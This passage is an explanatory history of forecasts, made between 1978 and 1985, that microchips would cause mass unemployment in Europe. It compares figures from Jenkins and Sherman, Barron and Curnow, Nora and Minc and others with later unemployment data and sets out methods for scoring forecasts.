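# How the microchip automation forecasts of 1978 to 1985 compared with what happened

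## What was the microchip, and why did it alarm people in 1978?

A microprocessor, or microchip, is a computer's central processing unit on a single piece of silicon. The American company Intel released one in 1971, and by the end of the decade manufacturers were selling them cheaply enough to put into ordinary machines. Between 1978 and 1985, officials, trade unionists, economists and journalists, most of them in Western Europe, tried to forecast the microchip's effects. Many expected technological unemployment, which arises when machines take over work faster than new work appears for the people they displace. Some also expected social unrest or a change in what governments could do, while others expected an economic boom.

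### A computer on one piece of silicon

Most integrated circuits of the 1970s did one fixed job, such as running a digital watch. A microprocessor follows stored instructions, so the same chip can do a different job when it is given different instructions. It takes in information from a keyboard or an instrument and, following the instructions, operates a device such as a screen or a valve.

The price fell because of how factories make chips. Norman's *Microelectronics at Work* (Worldwatch Institute, 1980) explained that once a firm has designed a circuit, it can print thousands of copies at once, and printing costs about the same however many components each copy holds. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, engineers roughly doubled the number of components per circuit every year. A single transistor cost about $10 in 1960, and twenty years later a transistor inside a circuit cost a fraction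 of a cent.

At such prices, manufacturers could save money by replacing mechanical parts with a chip. Norman gives the example of a sewing machine in which one circuit replaced some 350 cams, gears and other parts. Manufacturers were making the same change in typewriters, shop tills, machine tools and telephone exchanges. This change threatened the jobs of workers who had made and assembled the old parts, and of those who operated the old machines and might now do their work in half the time.

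### Jobs removed and jobs never created

People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about how many jobs were at stake. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982), the US government's labour data agency, described a refrigerator factory where one robot sprayed paint on the liners twice as fast as the two-person crew it replaced. The gross displacement, meaning the jobs removed before counting any new ones, was two jobs.

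If the factory's orders then double, the robot can handle the extra work alone. The old method would have required a second crew, so two more jobs are never created. Nobody loses a job through this forgone hiring, but it hurts applicants, who will never know that the vacancy might have existed.

The net employment effect is the balance of jobs gained and lost across the whole economy. It includes jobs building and repairing robots, the extra assembly jobs that doubled orders require, and jobs supplying whatever customers buy with the money they save on a cheaper refrigerator. The net effect can be positive or negative, and people can't tell which by looking only at the paint shop.

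Forgone hiring was already visible in the 1970s. Zeman (1979) surveyed the debate across the rich countries for the Canadian government in *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*, and reported two French case studies of banking, insurance and accounting. Staff numbers grew between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, but only about half as fast as the volume of work. The researchers had expected to find them falling. The figures could support a union's claim that jobs were being lost to the computer or an employer's claim that computers and hiring went together.

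### The economy of the late 1970s

At the height of the debate, *Microelectronics in the World Economy* noted that for 25 years after the Second World War, the industrial economies had adopted a great deal of new technology while unemployment fell to exceptionally low levels. The oil price rise of 1973 and 1974 ended that period. Growth slowed and prices rose. A second oil shock followed in 1979, and within a decade of the first, unemployment had doubled in most rich countries.

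Microchips had little to do with the recession, inflation or unemployment, and Ernest Braun (1981) wrote in *Futures with Microelectronics* that microelectronics had caused none of them. Politicians were worried about jobs before they were worried about chips. When the British prime minister, James Callaghan, took questions on 22 June 1978, members of Parliament pressed him about school leavers joining the unemployment register, and one proposed a 35-hour week to share out the work. Nobody mentioned microprocessors in the exchanges, which are recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons PQs*. But the public had just watched full employment disappear and was ready to believe that a new technology would end it for good.

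### How the subject reached governments

The French government acted first, when its ministers decided in April 1975 to appoint an official to head a commission on computers and society. In December 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wrote to Simon Nora, a senior finance inspector, to ask him for a preparatory report. The letter was about democracy and the French way of life and did not mention employment.

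Nora and a younger colleague, Alain Minc, delivered their report in January 1978, with employment near the centre of it. *The Computerization of Society*, the English edition (Nora and Minc, 1980), starts from the price of imported fuel. They argued that France needed a sound trade balance, enough jobs and a measure of social peace, but that the remedy for each now made the others worse. They expected "telematics", their word for computers joined by telecommunications, to raise productivity and, at first, unemployment. Employment might recover later if French firms used the productivity to win new markets. They called the timing of the two effects "a tricky matter" and denied that any of it was preordained. The report became a best-seller. Daniel Bell, the American sociologist who introduced the translation, compared its impact to that of a Jules Verne story.

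In Britain the subject reached the public through television. *Now the Chips are Down* (Goldwyn, 1978), an edition of the BBC science series *Horizon*, showed a machine reading a book aloud to a blind man, tills that let a supermarket check its cashiers' speed, word processors that supplied secretaries with standard paragraphs, and a robot learning to spray a chair. The billing for the broadcast, on 31 March, said the changes would "cost millions of jobs" and asked why nobody was talking about it. The film was less one-sided, and presented the EMI body scanner, a British invention, as an example of the new industries that chips made possible.

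A live studio debate followed. The programme index for the BBC's *Now The Chips Are Down* (1978) lists the guests as Mick McLean of the Science Policy Research Unit at Sussex University, Robert Clayton, technical director of the electrical company GEC, and Barrie Sherman, research director of the white-collar union ASTMS. Sherman later co-wrote the gloomiest British book on the subject. The debate ran for about 29 minutes, according to the timings in the BBC archive. The longest single stretch, nine minutes, was on employment and how to share out work and wealth, but about half of the debate was on whether Britain had already fallen too far behind to make its own chips and software.

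It is hard to establish how much the film changed. *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, the BBC's later history of its computing programmes, credits the film with helping to "galvanise a debate" and repeats a rumour that the cabinet saw it. On 28 February, a month before the broadcast, a minister answering a question about investment in the microelectronics industry described it as "a priority subject" (Hansard, 1978). On 25 May, eight weeks after the broadcast, a Conservative member asked about machines that would "eliminate many jobs", according to Hansard. In June Callaghan instructed the Central Policy Review Staff, the government's internal think tank, to act as the focal point for work on the social and employment implications, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard. Ministers therefore knew about the microchip before the film, but their concern may have shifted that spring from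 how to make chips to how chips would affect jobs.

The official inquiry into jobs was small. In July the Department of Employment set up a study group of three people, though according to Hansard the minister said other parts of the department were helping. Hansard also shows that a separate working party under Sir James Menter had not finished by December. The government put far more effort into promoting the technology. Also in July, the Department of Industry launched a £25 million programme to interest managers in microprocessors. A survey had found that about half of manufacturing firms knew of the technology and only 5 per cent were doing anything about it, according to UNIDO, the United Nations body for industrial development. By December the government had committed more than £400 million to microelectronics, according to the socialist writer Chris Harman, who took the figure from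 the *Financial Times*. His *Is a Machine After Your Job?* accused Labour ministers of ignoring the workers who had elected them.

Ministers had an argument for spending the money this way. The Central Policy Review Staff's report went to the National Economic Development Council, where ministers met employers and unions, on 6 December. According to Harman, who was unsympathetic to it, the report held that forecasts of several million unemployed had underestimated the new markets that the technology would create. Five days later an MP asked how many jobs would be lost and created by 1985 and 1990. The employment minister, John Golding, declined to give figures. He said in Hansard that the government was "neither complacent nor unduly pessimistic", and warned of mass unemployment if Britain failed to keep up with its competitors. A Labour MP had already complained, in Hansard for 28 November,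 of "a lot of fantastic romancing" about the effect on manpower.

Some Conservatives went further and dismissed the threat to jobs as "a non-problem" in a 1979 pamphlet, which survives in Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips*. They argued that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed, but feared that the new jobs would go to Germany and Japan.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

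Older readers had seen similar warnings in the 1960s. In 1962 the American social scientist Donald Michael published *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*. According to Zeman, Michael held that automation had displaced more than 1.5 million American factory workers in six years, that service jobs would offer only temporary refuge, and that clerks, professionals and managers would be displaced next. He gave no dates. Another writer complained in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that output had grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without producing work for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee sent its own warning, *The Triple Revolution*, to the White House, which replied that the president had asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

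Congress agreed, and the members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. Their report, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), separated two things that the alarmists had run together. Technology did throw particular workers out of particular jobs. The general level of unemployment depended on something else, which the commissioners set out as simple arithmetic. Unemployment holds steady when

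growth of output = growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − the rate at which working hours fall.

If output grows more slowly than that, unemployment rises, whatever the pace of automation. American output grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent from 1953 to 1960. The commissioners calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have stopped the rise in unemployment. After 1960 growth recovered to about 4.5 per cent, and the unemployment rate fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965. The commissioners concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." They also found no sharp break in the pace of technical progress and expected none within ten years.

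Zeman thought that this report had "effectively killed" discussion of technological unemployment in the United States and Canada. Yet in it the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress recommended a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs for people who could find no other work, and five of its members, including Reuther, regretted in a note that the text lacked urgency. The fall in unemployment, rather than the report, probably calmed the public.

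The alarmists of 1979 had reasons to think the same answer would not work again. The Commission's remedy was faster growth in demand, which governments could not easily provide while they were fighting inflation and paying for expensive oil. Michael's warning about offices also looked more plausible once word processors were on sale, and ASTMS printed posters with the slogan "One chip can replace 800 white collars". Their main reason was the speed of change. Zeman accepted that earlier technologies had taken decades to spread and that Michael had squeezed a long process into a short one, but he wrote that the chip was spreading "seven to ten times faster" than any technology before it. On this view, the predictions of the 1950s had only been early and would come true in the 1980s.

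The claim about speed was the weakest of these. Chip prices were certainly falling at an unprecedented rate, but the British survey of 1978, in which 5 per cent of manufacturers were doing something with chips, suggests that firms were not reorganising their work around them nearly as quickly.

### Alarm in Europe, calm in Japan and the United States

Zeman found "near panic" in Western Europe in 1979 but no fear in the Japanese material. Researchers in Japan had studied the question since the late 1960s. National trade unions there were weak, and large firms promised their core workers employment for life, so those workers could welcome robots without fearing dismissal. Japan also sold more microelectronics abroad than it bought, which Zeman called "exporting unemployment".

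The United States shared that last advantage. Zeman believed that its chip and computer firms were still creating more jobs than the technology removed. He also mentioned the lingering authority of the 1966 report, an economy too varied for anyone to see as a whole, and a complacent faith that new industries would appear. Dissenters at the Stanford Research Institute and in the car, postal and telephone unions had not made the chip's effect on jobs a national issue. As late as 1980, according to the abstract of *Microelectronics at work*, the debate had "yet to be joined in the United States".

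The need to import chips does not explain every country's reaction to them. It fits the British anxiety about competitors, but Zeman found almost no public debate in Italy, which was not a major chip producer. In Sweden, official statisticians had forecast losses of office jobs during the 1970s, but the number of office workers had kept rising. Norway had practically full employment until 1978, and its researchers had spent those years studying how computers affected working conditions.

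## How many jobs did forecasters say would go, and how did they arrive at the numbers?

The best-known forecast came from *The Collapse of Work* (1979), in which Clive Jenkins, general secretary of the union ASTMS, and his colleague Barrie Sherman predicted that five million people in Britain would be out of work. Other forecasts ranged from small losses in particular industries to a society in which few people had jobs, and some forecasters refused to give a figure.

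Forecasters disagreed partly because they counted different things. Some forecast the unemployment rate, which anyone can look up afterwards. Others estimated gross displacement, which is harder to check because new jobs can hide the loss. Still others estimated exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that a technology could do, whether or not firms adopted it. Journalists and trade unionists often quoted all three as if they were forecasts of how many people would be unemployed.

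### The main forecasts

Zeman collected most of the forecasts below in 1979. The figures for French banks and insurers come from Nora and Minc, George Ray's come from a press report that Harman quotes, and the minister's answer comes from Hansard (1978).

| Forecaster and affiliation | Date | Claim | Horizon | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Sherman, ASTMS | 1979 | Five million unemployed in Britain | 1990, the mid-1990s or 2000, depending on the account | Britain adopts the technology; up to 5.5 million if it refuses |
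| Sherman and colleagues, ASTMS discussion paper | 1979 | 3.8 million unemployed in Britain (15%), then 5.2 million (20%) | 1985, then 1991 | Results "depend on the assumptions" |
| Hines, Earth Resources Research, London | April 1978 | Nearly five million unemployed in Britain | 1990s | A possibility |
| Barron, of the chip maker Inmos, and Curnow, Sussex University | 1979 | 16% of British jobs displaced | About 15 years | Pessimistic case, before any rise in demand |
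| University of Warwick | 1978 | 10% unemployment in Britain | 1982 | None in Zeman's summary |
| Ray, National Institute of Economic and Social Research | July 1978 | 1.25 million fewer British service jobs | 12 years | A possibility |
| Stonier, University of Bradford | September 1979 | A tenth of the labour force can supply all material goods | 30 years | Education and research expand to employ others |
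| Siemens, German electrical company | 1976 | Machines could take over 25 to 30% of office jobs; firms could standardise 43% | 1990 | Technical potential |
| Prognos, research firm in Basel | 1978 | West German unemployment of 12%, against 4% without microelectronics | 1990 | Productivity grows much faster |
| Nora and Minc, French finance inspectors | January 1978 | Staff savings of up to 30% in banks and about 30% in insurance | Ten years | In banks, mostly forgone hiring |
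| Carré and Le Moigne, French critics of Nora and Minc | November 1978 | Four million more unemployed in France | 1985 | Only if the 30% held for all services, which they doubted |
| Pastré and colleagues, French researchers | 1979 | More than 200,000 French jobs eliminated, some tens of thousands created | 1985 | Preliminary results |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1974 | Bank employment grows by 3.3% a year to 1.7 million | 1985 | Assumes 4% unemployment nationally |
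| Hayman, Central Policy Review Staff | Autumn 1978 | Services could go on absorbing displaced workers | About 15 years | Britain stays competitive |
| Golding, British employment minister | December 1978 | No figure possible | An MP had asked about 1985 and 1990 | None |

### Five million unemployed

Accounts disagree about which date Jenkins and Sherman's forecast was for. Zeman gives 1990, but the passage Zeman quotes from their book is about the end of the century. Harman says the *Guardian* reported in May 1978 the same number from an ASTMS paper, but for the mid-1990s.

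The book also has a table of jobs by industry, in which Jenkins and Sherman started from 22.4 million jobs in 1978 and expected 21.3 million in 1983, 18.6 million in 1993 and 17.1 million in 2003. About 1.5 million people were already unemployed. If the number of people wanting work stayed level, there would be roughly 4.5 million unemployed in 1990 and 5.3 million in 1993, so the early 1990s fit the table best. Zeman's rate of 25 per cent for the forecast looks too high, since the ASTMS discussion paper of the same year gave a rate of 20 per cent for 5.2 million unemployed.

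Jenkins and Sherman expected up to 5.5 million unemployed if Britain rejected the technology and about five million if it embraced it. The five million is therefore not the number of people they thought the microchip would put out of work. By their figures, adopting the chip would leave up to half a million fewer people unemployed than rejecting it, presumably because Britain would otherwise lose markets to its competitors, as ministers also warned.

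Jenkins and Sherman also cited two groups of economists who reached similar totals but rejected the idea of technological unemployment and blamed a lack of economic expansion. Researchers at the Institute for Manpower Studies in Sussex expected 2.5 million unemployed in 1990 if the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, and 4.8 million if it grew by 2.5 per cent. The Cambridge Economic Policy Group expected 4.5 million if growth fell gradually from 3 per cent to zero. Because half a percentage point less growth added 2.3 million to the Sussex forecast, five million unemployed in 1990 would have been weak evidence that microchips were the cause.

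Jenkins and Sherman did not publish the method behind their industry table. One of them admitted that the figures were based on private surveys by ASTMS and other unions. Zeman concluded that the pair had studied a few leading companies in each industry and applied the results to the rest. They sorted jobs by degree of risk but did not quantify it. They warned readers to treat the losses as guidelines rather than estimates.

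The ASTMS discussion paper includes one such company case, that of Philips, the Dutch electrical manufacturer, which had about 425,000 workers. Philips estimated that even if its sales grew by 3 per cent a year for ten years, it would still be 56 per cent overmanned. ASTMS took this to mean that the company could shed more than half its workforce. Each remaining worker would then have to produce about three times as much, which requires productivity to grow by nearly 12 per cent a year for a decade. The case later appeared in *The Collapse of Work*, where, according to Zeman's summary, the cut was "some 60 per cent".

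The industry table at least makes claims that people could check. Jenkins and Sherman expected jobs in shops and wholesalers to fall from 2.7 million in 1978 to 1.6 million in 2003. Banking, insurance and finance would fall from 1.14 million to 780,000 in 1993 and 650,000 in 2003. Professional and scientific services, which included teaching and medicine, would stay at about 3.6 million. Even here the union was inconsistent, since in another ASTMS estimate, which Harman quotes, banking and insurance would already be down to 600,000 by the mid-1990s.

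Speirs (1984) gave a higher figure than five million. His master's thesis at Durham University, *The effects of microelectronics on employment and education*, put potential unemployment in Britain at 10 to 12 million by 1994 to 1999. He thanked the maker of *Now the Chips are Down* for starting his interest in the subject.

### Barron and Curnow's 16 per cent

Iann Barron and Ray Curnow explained their method in *The Future with Microelectronics* (1979), which was based on research they did between 1976 and 1978 for a board of the Department of Industry. Zeman thought it the most comprehensive and carefully documented of the Western studies. He also observed that trade unionists tended to stress the losses from new technology, while people close to management played them down. Barron and Curnow were an exception, because their figures were gloomy even though the department, which was promoting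 microchips, had paid for the work.

They first judged whether the risk to each group of workers was high, medium, low or zero. They then gave each level of risk a loss factor, which is the share of jobs that might disappear over about 15 years. The total is

potential job loss = the sum, over all groups, of workers in the group × loss factor.

Suppose that there are four groups of one million workers, one at each level of risk. The calculation goes like this:

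| Risk | Workers | Pessimistic factor | Jobs lost | Optimistic factor | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 25% | 250,000 |
| Medium | 1,000,000 | 25% | 250,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Low | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Zero | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 4,000,000 | | 850,000 | | 360,000 |

Both cases cover the same workers and jobs. The optimistic factors are close to the pessimistic ones moved down a row, so misjudging every group by one level of risk would produce roughly the gap between 850,000 and 360,000. Barron and Curnow judged the risk by talking to knowledgeable people, reading published work and studying five industries, including watches and newspapers. They called the technique "intelligent extrapolation" and accepted that it was subjective.

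Barron and Curnow applied the method to real British figures for each sector and got a loss of between 7 and 18 per cent of all jobs. In the pessimistic case, people who handled information would lose 27 per cent of their jobs, industrial workers 22 per cent, other service workers 9 per cent and farm workers 3 per cent. They also ran the calculation on 240 separate occupations, using the pessimistic factors, and got the 16 per cent loss that other writers quoted. Those at risk included proofreaders, secretaries, filing clerks, draughtsmen, meter readers and programmers.

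The formula leaves out demand, although firms might send more letters once word processing made them cheaper. Barron and Curnow, who recognised this, estimated that information occupations made up 65 per cent of the workforce, so even moderate productivity gains could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent unless demand rose enough to make up the difference.

Others often left out that condition when they repeated the figure. In an overview, Zeman wrote that Barron and Curnow "predict 16 per cent unemployment by 1990". This treated potential displacement as unemployment and made the forecast period several years shorter. Even if nobody who lost a job had found another, the figure would have been wrong, because about 5 per cent of the workforce was already unemployed and the rate would have reached about 20 per cent.

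A loss of 16 per cent of jobs over 15 years is also gradual, at little more than 1 per cent a year. Industrial productivity in the rich countries had grown by about 4.5 per cent a year over the previous 15 years, according to a paper that Zeman summarises, and unemployment was low in most of those years.

Zeman found only one other comprehensive attempt to quantify the effects, by Stephen Peitchinis, an economist at the University of Calgary. Peitchinis had three experts score the impact on each Canadian industry on a scale of ten, then multiplied the score by the industry's share of national output. The results rank the industries but can't be converted into a number of jobs. Like Jenkins and Sherman, and Barron and Curnow, he treated each part of the economy separately. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin's later model of American industries was meant to fill that gap.

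Prognos, the firm in Basel, came closer than the other forecasters to isolating the effect of the chip. Its researchers projected West German unemployment in 1990 at about 12 per cent with microelectronics and 4 per cent without, a difference of eight percentage points. The result depends on their assumption that microelectronics would raise productivity growth from 3.7 to 6.1 per cent a year. They expected the largest gains in farming.

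### Nora and Minc's 30 per cent

Nora and Minc called economic models deficient and relied mainly on surveys of what managers at large French employers expected to happen in their own firms. They reported that banks could make staff savings of up to 30 per cent over ten years, and insurers about as much.

Nora and Minc explained that banks could make the savings without dismissing anyone. The 30 per cent was the extra staff that banks would have needed to handle growing business with their old methods. On this reading, a bank with 1,000 employees that would otherwise have needed 1,300 could stay at 1,000. Banks had been increasing their staff by 5 to 10 per cent a year but had recently begun to hire far fewer people. To avoid the extra hiring, managers would have to reorganise the work, which staff and unions might resist. Some insurance companies had already stopped installing the new systems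 because they feared how their employees would react.

Nora and Minc gave no percentage for the other services they examined. They expected electronic messages to gradually replace business and government mail, which made up 60 per cent of postal traffic, but found the pace too uncertain to predict. They expected computers to have a "massive" effect on the employment of France's 800,000 secretaries, but could not estimate its size from the available statistics. Large manufacturers expected to grow without taking on more people. Nora and Minc thought intuitively that their findings held for the whole service sector, but said that nobody could yet measure the extent.

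Reduced hiring was still serious for France, because the service sector had for years provided jobs for women entering the labour market and for a growing population, while farms and factories raised their productivity.

Others repeated the figure without this distinction. Zeman wrote that, according to the French report, 30 per cent of employees in banks and insurance would be "redundant within 10 years". ASTMS told its members that French banks could reduce their staff by 30 per cent. Both versions suggest that people would leave the banks.

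Carré and Le Moigne then applied the 30 per cent to all service workers, in an article calling for a counter-report. They assumed that France would have a workforce of 24 million in 1985, half of it in services. Thirty per cent of those 12 million people is 3.6 million, which they rounded up to four million. France already had 1.4 million unemployed, so the total would be 5.4 million, twice the national statistics institute's most pessimistic projection of 2.7 million.

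The calculation extended a figure for banks and insurance to every shop, school and hospital, and counted hires that would not be made as dismissals. It also assumed that ten years of change would happen in seven. Carré and Le Moigne did not believe the result and, from what they knew of the United States and Japan, expected something milder. They wanted to show that Nora and Minc had either published figures that nobody should trust or announced a catastrophe without proposing a remedy. The criticism was partly unfair because Nora and Minc had declined to make this extrapolation, although they had invited it by saying that intuition supported one. The preliminary French study by Pastré and colleagues, which also looked ahead to 1985, estimated that a little over 200,000 jobs would be eliminated, about a twentieth of Carré and Le Moigne's total.

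Forgone hiring is hard to measure even afterwards. Swedish government statisticians tried in 1977 by asking how many people it would have taken to do the computers' work by hand. They estimated that computers had removed or prevented between 60,000 and 90,000 jobs by 1975 and created about 30,000. Zeman objected that many of the missing jobs in such estimates were "fictitious", because without computers some services would have been too slow and expensive for customers to buy, so nobody would have hired staff to provide them. By the same reasoning, the French bank in the example might never have grown to 1,300.

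### The Siemens office study and Stonier's tenth

Siemens finished its study, *Büro 1990* ("Office 1990"), in 1976 but did not publish it, so most people who cited it had never seen it. Günter Friedrichs, who ran the automation department of the German metalworkers' union, gave the fullest account. The researchers examined 2.7 million office jobs and judged that firms could standardise 43 per cent of them, turning them into fixed routines that a clerk may still carry out, and that machines could take over 25 to 30 per cent. In public administration, the shares were 75 and 38 per cent.

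This was an exposure estimate, and the lower figure amounts to between 675,000 and 810,000 jobs. Both the percentage and the total grew as others repeated them. In the version that reached Zeman, technology could eliminate 40 per cent of office work, close to the share that firms could standardise. German trade unions applied 40 per cent to all five million secretaries and typists in the country and calculated that two million jobs were under threat. According to Harman, the *Guardian* reported in September 1978 that more than two million German clerical staff could be redundant by 1985. That was at least two and a half times what the study supported for the jobs it covered, and the date was five years earlier than the study's. Some increase was reasonable because Siemens had examined only part of the country's offices, but 25 to 30 per cent of five million is only 1.25 to 1.5 million.

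Tom Stonier's forecast changed even more in the retelling. He told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1979 that within 30 years a tenth of the labour force could probably provide all the food, clothing, appliances and other material goods people needed. In Zeman's overview this became a prediction that no more than a tenth of the population would have jobs in the present sense of the word. Stonier's original claim was only about employment in farming and manufacturing, and it is compatible with full employment. He was alarmed, and expected the technology to destroy five to ten jobs for each one it created, but he wanted the government to double spending on education by the mid-1980s and double it again by the mid-1990s so that people could move into what he called the information sector.

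### Forecasters who expected little loss or gave no figure

Carolyn Hayman, an economist at the Central Policy Review Staff, made the most detailed case against the forecasts of three to five million unemployed. Harman reports that she told the *Observer* in October 1978 that "the service industries could continue to absorb people displaced". In a paper the following month, she argued that the alarming forecasts overestimated how fast firms would take up microelectronics and neglected new markets. The Review Staff's December report made the same criticism about new markets. The Canadian Ministry of State for Science and Technology's *Microelectronics* (1980) made a similar point, noting that much of the market for chips was in new products such as electronic games.

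Hayman drew her evidence from particular workplaces. Word processors more than doubled a typist's output, so in theory an employer could dismiss half the typists, but she found that such gains did not automatically lead to job losses. Firms had automated warehouses to keep better track of stock, and hotels had installed reservation systems that cut paperwork without cutting staff. In the British civil service, computers had removed four jobs for every one they directly created. But the number of people working in its computer services had risen by 15 per cent between 1970 and 1977, partly because computers gave people ideas for new work.

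The Central Policy Review Staff concluded that change would be gradual and would affect how companies were organised and what they made more than how many people they employed. It considered a loss of competitiveness the greatest danger to British jobs. These conclusions were reasonable given the early cases, but those cases could not show what would happen once most offices had the machines. Hayman herself accepted that the new telephone exchanges would need only a tenth of the direct labour. She also gave no number for the jobs that services would provide, so her forecast is harder to test or prove wrong than Jenkins and Sherman's.

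Critics doubted that services could do what she expected. Harman called it "the most unlikely prospect of all", because the new machines would remove jobs soonest in banks, shops and government offices. Zeman pointed out that services had supplied over 90 per cent of new jobs in Canada since 1948, and took this as a sign that they had little room for more workers. The same figure could equally have suggested that services were very good at creating jobs.

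The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did publish numbers, and most were not alarming. In 1974 it projected that employment in American banks would grow by 3.3 per cent a year until 1985, even as computers and cash machines spread. But its projections that year assumed national unemployment of 4 per cent, so they could indicate which industries would grow or shrink but not whether technology would raise unemployment overall.

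Other researchers gave no total. The Battelle Institute in Frankfurt examined 14 new technologies in the machine-building industry of Baden-Württemberg and found that each might cut up to 5 per cent of jobs. Its researchers did not add these maximums together, which would have given 70 per cent, and wrote that nobody could yet determine the net effect. They expected no revolutionary change before 1990.

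The Trades Union Congress, the federation to which most British unions belonged, was also more cautious than ASTMS. In July 1979 its General Council noted that some of the gloomier forecasters had already softened their views. It expected detailed studies of particular industries to produce lower estimates, and rejected the idea that microelectronics must bring any particular level of unemployment.

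Golding gave Parliament no figures and declined to say which industries would change most. He had good reason, because the published numbers depended so much on guesses. But in the same answer in Hansard he warned of mass unemployment if Britain fell behind, which was also a forecast, and he offered no figure or method to support it.

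## Did mass unemployment come, and did microchips cause it?

Mass unemployment did come, but on a smaller scale than Jenkins and Sherman expected, and microchips were probably a minor cause. In Britain the official unemployment count passed three million early in 1982, about twice the 1978 figure. The unemployment rate peaked at 11.9 per cent in May 1984, according to official figures in CEIC's *United Kingdom Labour Force Survey*. By 2000 the rate had returned to its 1979 level.

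### Rules for scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast should start with what the forecaster claimed, for which date and on what conditions, and then compare that claim with an official series that measures the same thing. The unemployment rate, for example, has several versions. The rates that Golding gave Parliament in April 1978 were shares of employees only, leaving out the self-employed and the armed forces (Hansard, 1978). Two million unemployed would be 8 per cent of 25 million employees but about 7 per cent of a workforce of 28 million.

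A forecast should also be more accurate than a naive one. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, used two naive forecasts. The no-change forecast keeps the latest figure, and the trend forecast repeats the last change over the next period of the same length. British unemployment rose from a low of 3.4 per cent in late 1973 to an average of 5.4 per cent in 1979, so the no-change forecast is 5.4 per cent for every later year. The trend forecast adds two points every six years, which gives 7.4 per cent for 1985 and 9.4 per cent for 1991.

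In *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997) had no established criteria for calling a projection good or bad, and left users to judge whether a perfectly accurate one would have changed their decisions. A reasonable margin of error for an unemployment rate forecast is two percentage points, since a change of definition alone can move the rate by one point.

Cause needs a separate judgement, because a forecaster can get the number right for reasons that have nothing to do with microchips. The five verdicts are:

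- *Borne out*: the outcome arrived by the date, for the reason given if the forecaster gave one.
- *Borne out late*: it arrived for that reason, but after the date.
- *Right figure but wrong cause*: the number was close, but something else produced it.
- *Wrong*: the number or the direction was well off.
- *Untestable*: the forecaster gave no figure or date, or forecast something that nobody records.

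Gross displacement usually can't be checked against official figures. In May 1983 an MP asked how many jobs electronics, engineering and four other industries had lost in each of the previous four years. The minister replied that information on job losses or gains was not available, and gave only the net change in employment (Hansard, 1983). Barron and Curnow's 16 per cent was a loss before any rise in demand, so there is no official figure to compare it with.

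Most of these forecasts also cannot receive a probability score. The usual one, the Brier score, is

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gave five million unemployed a 70 per cent chance would score 0.49 when it failed to happen, and someone who gave it 20 per cent would score 0.04, which is better. But the forecasters of 1978 and 1979 wrote that an outcome was possible, or simply that it would come. Hines's "possibility" of nearly five million is compatible with a probability of 5 per cent or of 60.

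Even if the forecasts had given probabilities, there would be little to average, because the British ones all covered one economy over the same few years. A single recession could make a whole group of them look good or bad. Stekler and Thomas raise the same problem about projections for a single year, which may turn out to be unusual. They recommend measuring the size of the error and also checking whether the forecaster foresaw the main trends and beat a simple benchmark.

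### How well the professionals did

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had better data than any trade union and has published reviews of its old projections. In 1970 it assumed that 3 per cent of the civilian labour force would be unemployed in 1980. Carey and Kasunic reported in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* that the actual rate was 7.1 per cent. Yet the BLS projection of total employment was only 2.2 per cent too low. BLS had also underestimated the labour force, mainly because more women took jobs than it expected, and this partly offset its error on unemployment.

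Individual occupations were harder to forecast. BLS's average error across the 64 that Carey and Kasunic could compare was 22 per cent, and extending past employment trends in a straight line would have been more accurate for 46 of them. Some of the straight-line forecasts had large errors, however, so BLS was slightly more accurate when occupations were weighted by size. BLS failed to foresee 12 of the 18 declines. For example, it expected the number of telephone operators to rise by 14 per cent, but the number fell by 29 per cent.

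Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, compared five sets of projections that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made for years between 1970 and 1995. BLS always got the direction right for the major groups of occupations, but its accuracy did not improve as its data and models did. In both sets that cover the arrival of the microchip, total employment grew faster than BLS expected. It grew by 20 per cent between 1980 and 1990, against a projected 19 per cent, and by 22 per cent between 1984 and 1995, against a projected 15 per cent.

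Stekler and Thomas tested the projections BLS made in 1988 for 2000 and found that they did about as well as the naive forecasts in most comparisons. They ranked 174 industries by forecast growth and by actual growth. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match) both for BLS and for a method that simply repeated each industry's past growth.

BLS projections were usually too cautious. Saunders (1992), in *BLS employment projections for 1990*, found that BLS often failed to foresee major structural shifts, and Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimated that it has historically understated the change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, mostly blamed the errors on conservative assumptions about how industries would staff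 their work. But according to Stekler and Thomas, they also found that some occupations grew faster than projected because the automation BLS expected never arrived.

A trade union with a private survey was unlikely to forecast unemployment over 15 years more accurately than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Optimistic assumptions could also be as far out as gloomy forecasts. The BLS assumed 3 per cent unemployment for 1975, and the actual rate was 5.5 percentage points higher.

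### Unemployment and jobs from 1979 to 2000

The unemployment rates below are official annual percentages. The British, French and American rates are based on labour force surveys, while the West German rates count people registered at labour offices as a share of employees plus the unemployed. Older versions of the French series are one or two percentage points higher.

| Country | 1979 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
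|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.4 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| France | about 5 | about 9 | about 8 | about 10 | about 8.5 |
| West Germany (western states after 1990) | 3.8 | 9.3 | 7.2 | about 9 | about 8.5 |
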